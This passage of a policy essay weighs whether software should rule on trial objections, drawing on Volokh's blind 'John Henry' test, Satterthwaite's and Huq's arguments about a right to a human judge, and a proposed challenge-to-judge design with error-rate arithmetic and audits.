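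A record would be easier to enforce, and the AI Act offers a model. For remote biometric identification, the logs must identify the people who verified each match, normally at least two. Having two judges confirm every ruling on an objection would be absurd, but software could log the time of each suggestion and ruling without taking up court time. If a suggestion appeared 0.4 seconds before the ruling, an appeal judge could then see that nobody had had time to verify it.

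## Two opposite proposals: a blind test for machine judges, or a right to a human one

The EU's law, India's draft rules and the guidance for American federal courts all assume that a person, not court software, should make the final decision. But in *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) proposed that courts accept a program as a judge once expert readers, not knowing who wrote what, find its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, Satterthwaite (2025), the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argued that a fair trial requires access to a human judge. Both were thinking mainly of whole cases, and their arguments look different when applied to a one-word ruling on an objection to a neighbour's remark.

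### Ten judges, ten cases and a blind panel

Volokh calls his competition the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in an American folk song who raced a steam drill, won, and died of the effort. For judges it would run roughly like this:

1. The organisers give the same cases, say ten, to the program and to ten human judges.
2. Each contestant decides every case and writes an opinion.
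3. A panel of perhaps ten experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing which came from the program.
4. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average human contestant's do.

The railway could not hire a team of John Henrys, so the drill only had to beat the average worker. Likewise, a program would only have to match the average judge of the kind it would replace. The standard would be higher for a program meant for the Supreme Court than for one meant for a local trial court.

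Volokh uses persuasion as the measure because lawyers often disagree about which answer is correct, and because in ordinary litigation the winner is whoever persuades the judge. By "persuade" he means that the reader agrees with the result, not just that the reader admires the argument. He also argues that a program able to write good briefs would need little more to become a judge. It could write the best opinion for each possible outcome, estimate which one readers would find most convincing, and adopt it.

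Volokh calls the last step the AI Promotion. A law firm's partners check every draft a junior lawyer writes until they trust the junior's work, then make the junior a partner and stop checking. Volokh would have courts treat software the same way. It would start by drafting for judges and take over the decision if they almost never had to change its drafts. He thinks one benefit would be removing the judge's own prejudices, which an AI assistant cannot do while the judge still decides.

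He accepts that the US Constitution means human judges when it requires federal judges to take an oath and receive a salary, so most federal judges could not be replaced without an amendment. He worries more about hackers, and about lawyers who exploit glitches, than about whether a machine can be said to reason.

### What the panel would read when the ruling is one word

The test requires written opinions, but judges usually rule on objections without writing one. Volokh partly recognizes this problem, writing that a machine that only issued decisions would probably not be credible. People accept unexplained rulings from human judges because they trust the judge's character or oath, or because busy courts have no time to explain, but an AI judge has "no personal bona fides" and must rely on its written reasons.

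Asking every contestant to write reasons afterwards would mostly test writing. A good program could produce a polished justification for either sustaining or overruling the objection to the neighbour's shout. Volokh concedes that a program's explanation need not match how it reached the result, but replies that human judges often cannot say why they ruled as they did either. If so, reasons written later are a poor guide to how well anyone rules in four seconds.

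A different test from the same article suits objections better. For questions of fact, which have a correct answer, Volokh would show the contestants recorded testimony from cases in which later evidence has settled what happened, and count how often each was correct. He includes the facts behind admissibility rulings among these questions. For objections, an organiser could stop each recording at the objection, give the contestants a few seconds to rule, and mark their answers against an agreed key, as in the mock-trial experiment modelled on Dane County.

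Ten recordings would be far too few to show whether the software or the judge was better. Under the assumptions used earlier, a judge gets 5% of rulings wrong and the software 2%, so the software would have an 82% chance of a perfect score on ten rulings and the judge a 60% chance. Telling those error rates apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 600 rulings each from the software and from judges. A court system that plans to use the software in thousands of trials could afford that.

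The choice of panel matters too. The strongest model in Posner and Saran's experiments followed the governing law much more often than the federal judges did. If retired judges share the habits of serving ones, a blind panel might prefer opinions that depart from the law to help a sympathetic party, and mark the program down for following it. Volokh would probably answer that the organisers can ask the panel any question they like, including which ruling is legally correct. But the result would then depend on what the organisers value, and people who disagree about how judges should decide cases would also disagree about whether the test is a good one.

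Law professor Tim Wu argues in the Los Angeles Review of Books that a patient has little reason to prefer a human doctor to a more accurate machine, but that success in law is harder to measure because people consider legitimacy and fair procedure part of a just result. His argument weakens Volokh's analogies with doctors and drivers when the question is who should go to prison. It matters less for a hearsay objection, where most lawyers would accept that a ruling can be wrong.

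### Consistency, for hearsay and for photographs

Volokh thinks persuasion measures performance equally well for fixed rules and looser standards, and he includes Rule 403's balance between proof and unfair prejudice among the judgment calls a panel could assess. But if six of the ten panellists would admit the photograph of the injured plaintiff and four would exclude it, a program that admits it wins only because of who is on the panel, since a slightly different panel would have favored the program that excludes it.

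This affects how much a court gains from consistency. If software applied the hearsay definition correctly every time, a lawyer preparing the crossroads case would know before trial that the neighbour's remark could be admitted to explain why the witness phoned the police. That predictability would be useful and would probably settle some cases early. But there is no agreed answer on whether to admit the photograph, so the software could not be consistently right about it. Using one model in every courtroom would still treat similar plaintiffs alike, but it would do so by setting one limit for the whole court system on how much gore a jury may see.

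Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, expect machine judging to have its greatest effect in areas now left to discretionary moral judgment, as the legal system comes to value standardisation more. This might happen to Rule 403. Rulemakers who wanted software to handle photographs could replace the rule's balancing test with something the software could apply reliably, such as a limit of two pictures per injury. That might be a decent rule for photographs, but it wouldn't work for the kinds of prejudice nobody had anticipated, which are the reason for having a standard.

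### Does a fair trial require a human?

Satterthwaite bases her position on Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that guarantees a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. The UN committee that interprets the treaty allows no exceptions to this right. If the right includes a human judge, no saving of time or money could justify using a machine instead.

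The treaty does not mention humans, since its drafters had no reason to. Satterthwaite "considers" access to a human judge to be required, and supports this mainly with what judges told her. Some said that family cases need human understanding, others that only a human verdict respects a defendant's dignity, and others that AI cannot reason and so cannot give reasoned decisions. The last argument is weaker now that AI systems have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. The argument about dignity does not depend on what the software can do. A Polish article, *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human"), reads the treaty and the European Convention on Human Rights in the same way, but wants the requirement made explicit, which suggests that a court could read them otherwise.

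Whether the right to a human judge covers rulings on objections is a harder question. Volokh mentions an older suggestion that courts might try AI first on procedural matters, where people may feel that less is at stake, though he declines to predict whether they would. Satterthwaite, discussing software that sorts and assigns cases, warns that procedural acts can affect people's rights as much as the final decision does. The stakes of an objection vary. A lawyer loses ten seconds rephrasing a leading question if the software wrongly sustains an objection to it, but wrongly excluding a defendant's only alibi witness may decide the case.

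Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, asked what could justify such a right and found no general answer. Huq, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, was writing about decisions by the state, and he considered four kinds of justification:

- **Accuracy.** Humans can be worse. The city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was good at locating dangerous water pipes, after public pressure, and its human choices found far fewer of them.
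- **The person's interest in taking part and being given reasons.** A lawyer can address an argument to software, and a judge who says "overruled" gives no reasons.
- **The idea that machines judge people by group patterns.** Huq doubts that human decision-makers always look at the individual either.
- **Effects on society.** Machines may concentrate power, make officials complacent, or stop the law from developing. Huq takes these seriously but thinks audits and limits on powerful organisations would work better than a right that each person must enforce alone.

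The answers under the second heading apply his question to courtroom objections, which he did not discuss. Instead of a right to a human decision, he suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning roughly that the tool uses sound data, meets professional standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a right to better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them.

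Huq is not a supporter of machine judges. He excludes many matters that courts now resolve by trial, because machines need something measurable to predict and because he thinks they are unsuited to decisions with a moral element. The first reason was about the prediction tools of 2020 and does not fit language models well. The second still applies to some objections. On Huq's view, a human judge should keep ruling on Rule 403 objections but might not need to decide whether a statement meets the definition of hearsay.

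He also observes that people are involved in machine decisions at some stage, if only in designing the tool, so the argument is about when a person comes in. For objections, a person who comes in three seconds after the ruling is much more useful than one who comes in two years later on appeal. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) goes further than Huq and concludes that the right in EU data protection law has "failed on all counts", and that the law should look for other ways to give people some control over what happens to them.

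### Someone who can be asked why

Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, thinks a jury's verdict shows that its members are willing to answer for the punishment, which comparisons of accuracy miss. Jurors have to live with the possibility that they are punishing an innocent person, and they use their doubt to decide whether to keep talking or acquit. Software can report how uncertain it is, but it has nothing to lose by being wrong. Requiring a unanimous verdict also lets the twelve jurors share a heavy responsibility.

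Chakravarti's argument is about judging guilt, and most rulings on objections, such as those to leading questions, are much less serious. Judge Roy Ferguson says in ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm* that AI fails on credibility, empathy and mercy. But the hearsay rule has no exception for mercy, and a judge applying it usually leaves the jury to decide whether the neighbour was telling the truth. Chakravarti's argument does apply to the alibi witness, because whoever excludes that evidence has helped to convict the defendant.

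Accountability for a ruling also requires somebody who can be questioned or disciplined. Human judges are less accountable than they first appear, because a judge who wrongly sustains one objection will almost never have to explain it. But people can recognise over months that a judge is careless or biased, complain, and get a reply from a person. The equivalent for software would be a court official who had to explain why the program kept mishandling excited utterances.

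That official could explain a ruling only with access to the system. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When 'Your Honor' Is a Robot?*, objects that AI for courts is mostly proprietary, so nobody can expose its reasoning or argue against it on appeal, while its owner can alter it in secret. He also expects it to reproduce the racism in the decisions it learned from. A test on recorded objections could check for this bias by changing only the witness's race and seeing whether the rulings change. Access is a matter of contract and law, and a court that cannot get it should not buy the product.

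### What speed would buy

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now runs the American Arbitration Association, makes the best-known case for machine decisions. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) describes how she reviewed complaints that judges had overlooked evidence or failed to rule on an issue. She argues that a machine would make mistakes too, but it would not run short of time, and it could show its work and check that it had dealt with every issue. She also thinks machine decisions could help people who cannot afford ordinary legal services, according to Legal Tech News' *How AI, ADR Can Clear Access to Justice Bottlenecks* (2026).

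Most of this concerns disputes that wait months for a decision. Judges already rule on objections in seconds, so speed is a weak reason to let a machine do it. Software could save time mainly in the occasional bench conference. If, to use invented figures, a long trial had 15 of these and software cut each from four minutes to two, the court would gain half an hour.

A better argument for the software is that it can explain its rulings. It could store a sentence of reasons for each of 200 rulings, which no judge has time to do. According to the American Arbitration Association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights*, McCormack also believes people are more likely to accept a result when their own claims are restated to them. Someone like Daniel Jensen, who represented himself in a jury trial in Georgia, might benefit from a line on a screen telling him that the court had excluded an answer as hearsay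 and that he could still ask what the witness had personally seen. A judge could turn on this feature and still make every ruling.

McCormack's service depends on consent, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, also treats consent as the limit. Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026) reports a lecture in Sydney in which he predicted that people would come to accept machine decisions in small disputes because of cost. But he said courts might be unable to impose them on unwilling parties, and that removing human judges would need legislation. Satterthwaite is more cautious even about small claims, because the person bringing one may depend heavily on the money.

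### A machine ruling that either side can take to the judge

Between these positions lies software that rules subject to challenge. To let the judge step in before the witness answers, it might work like this:

1. A lawyer objects and names the ground, and the other may reply in a sentence.
2. The software shows its ruling on screens that the lawyers, judge and witness can see but the jury cannot.
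3. For three seconds, either lawyer can press a button to challenge it, and the witness waits.
4. If someone does, the judge hears both lawyers and rules. If nobody does, the software's ruling stands.

The wait would add ten minutes to a trial with 200 objections. In a sense, the design only extends what courts already do. Most evidence comes in without a ruling because nobody objects, and the law leaves it to the parties to ask for one.

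Suppose, for illustration, that the software makes 200 rulings, four of them wrong, and that the lawyers challenge 20, including three of the wrong ones. The judge then decides 20 objections instead of 200. If the judge gets all 20 right, 17 challenges fail, the judge corrects three errors, and one error remains. Under the earlier assumption, a judge working alone would have made ten errors.

That result assumes the judge never errs, but the challenged points will be the difficult ones. If the judge gets two of the 20 wrong, the trial still has three errors. If the judge gets three wrong, the total is back to four, the same as if no challenges were allowed. And if half of the judge's usual ten errors fall on these 20 points, the total is six. A court would then have to decide whether access to a human judge is worth two extra errors. Satterthwaite would say yes, since she reads the right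 as including a human judge. Volokh would probably say no if his test had gone well.

The lawyers matter as much as the judge, because each side will challenge only the errors that hurt it. If the four errors fall evenly, two harm each party, and a plaintiff without a lawyer might not notice either of his, so both would stand. It would be fairer for the judge to keep ruling on everything in a trial like that.

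Challenges also need some limit, or an anxious lawyer will challenge every ruling and the judge will be back to making 200 of them, with added delay. Tennis dealt with this by taking away a player's right to challenge line calls after a few mistakes. A court could hardly deny a defendant facing prison a human ruling because his lawyer had lost earlier challenges over leading questions. The judge's visible irritation, which already restrains lawyers who object too much, is probably the best limit available.

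Vos warns that a judge shown 1,000 machine decisions will end up approving them because of time and cost. Twenty challenges in a long trial are a much lighter load, and each comes with a lawyer arguing that the software is wrong. But a judge who rejects 17 of those 20 will learn to expect the software to be right, and may start rejecting valid challenges too.

The most obvious refinement is to send every Rule 403 objection straight to the judge, and Huq's limit on moral decisions also supports this. Herbert Dixon, a retired judge quoted by ABA Journal, expects AI judging to begin with short matters decided on documents, where nobody's credibility is in question. The nearest equivalent here is the written objections to exhibits that lawyers file weeks before a trial. Challenges at that stage would take up no time in front of a jury, and the court would learn its error rate before the software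 ruled on objections to live testimony.

The surviving error would still be a problem because nobody would have noticed it. Huq suggests frequent audits as a guard against complacency, and they would suit this design. If specialists later re-marked ten unchallenged rulings chosen at random from each trial, they would have only a 1 in 18 chance of finding that trial's surviving error. Over 1,000 trials, though, they would find about 56. If most of those errors involved the same kind of remark, the court would know what to fix. At two minutes a ruling, re-marking all 10,000 would take about 330 hours.

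An audit would not help the party who lost in the meantime. An appeal might not either, because nobody has settled whether a lawyer who doesn't challenge the software's ruling gives up the point. If the lawyer can still raise it on appeal, a lawyer who spots the mistake has a reason to keep quiet until then. Rulemakers would have to choose, and treating the original objection as enough would be kinder to the client, since the lawyer did raise the point and the court decided to let a program answer it.
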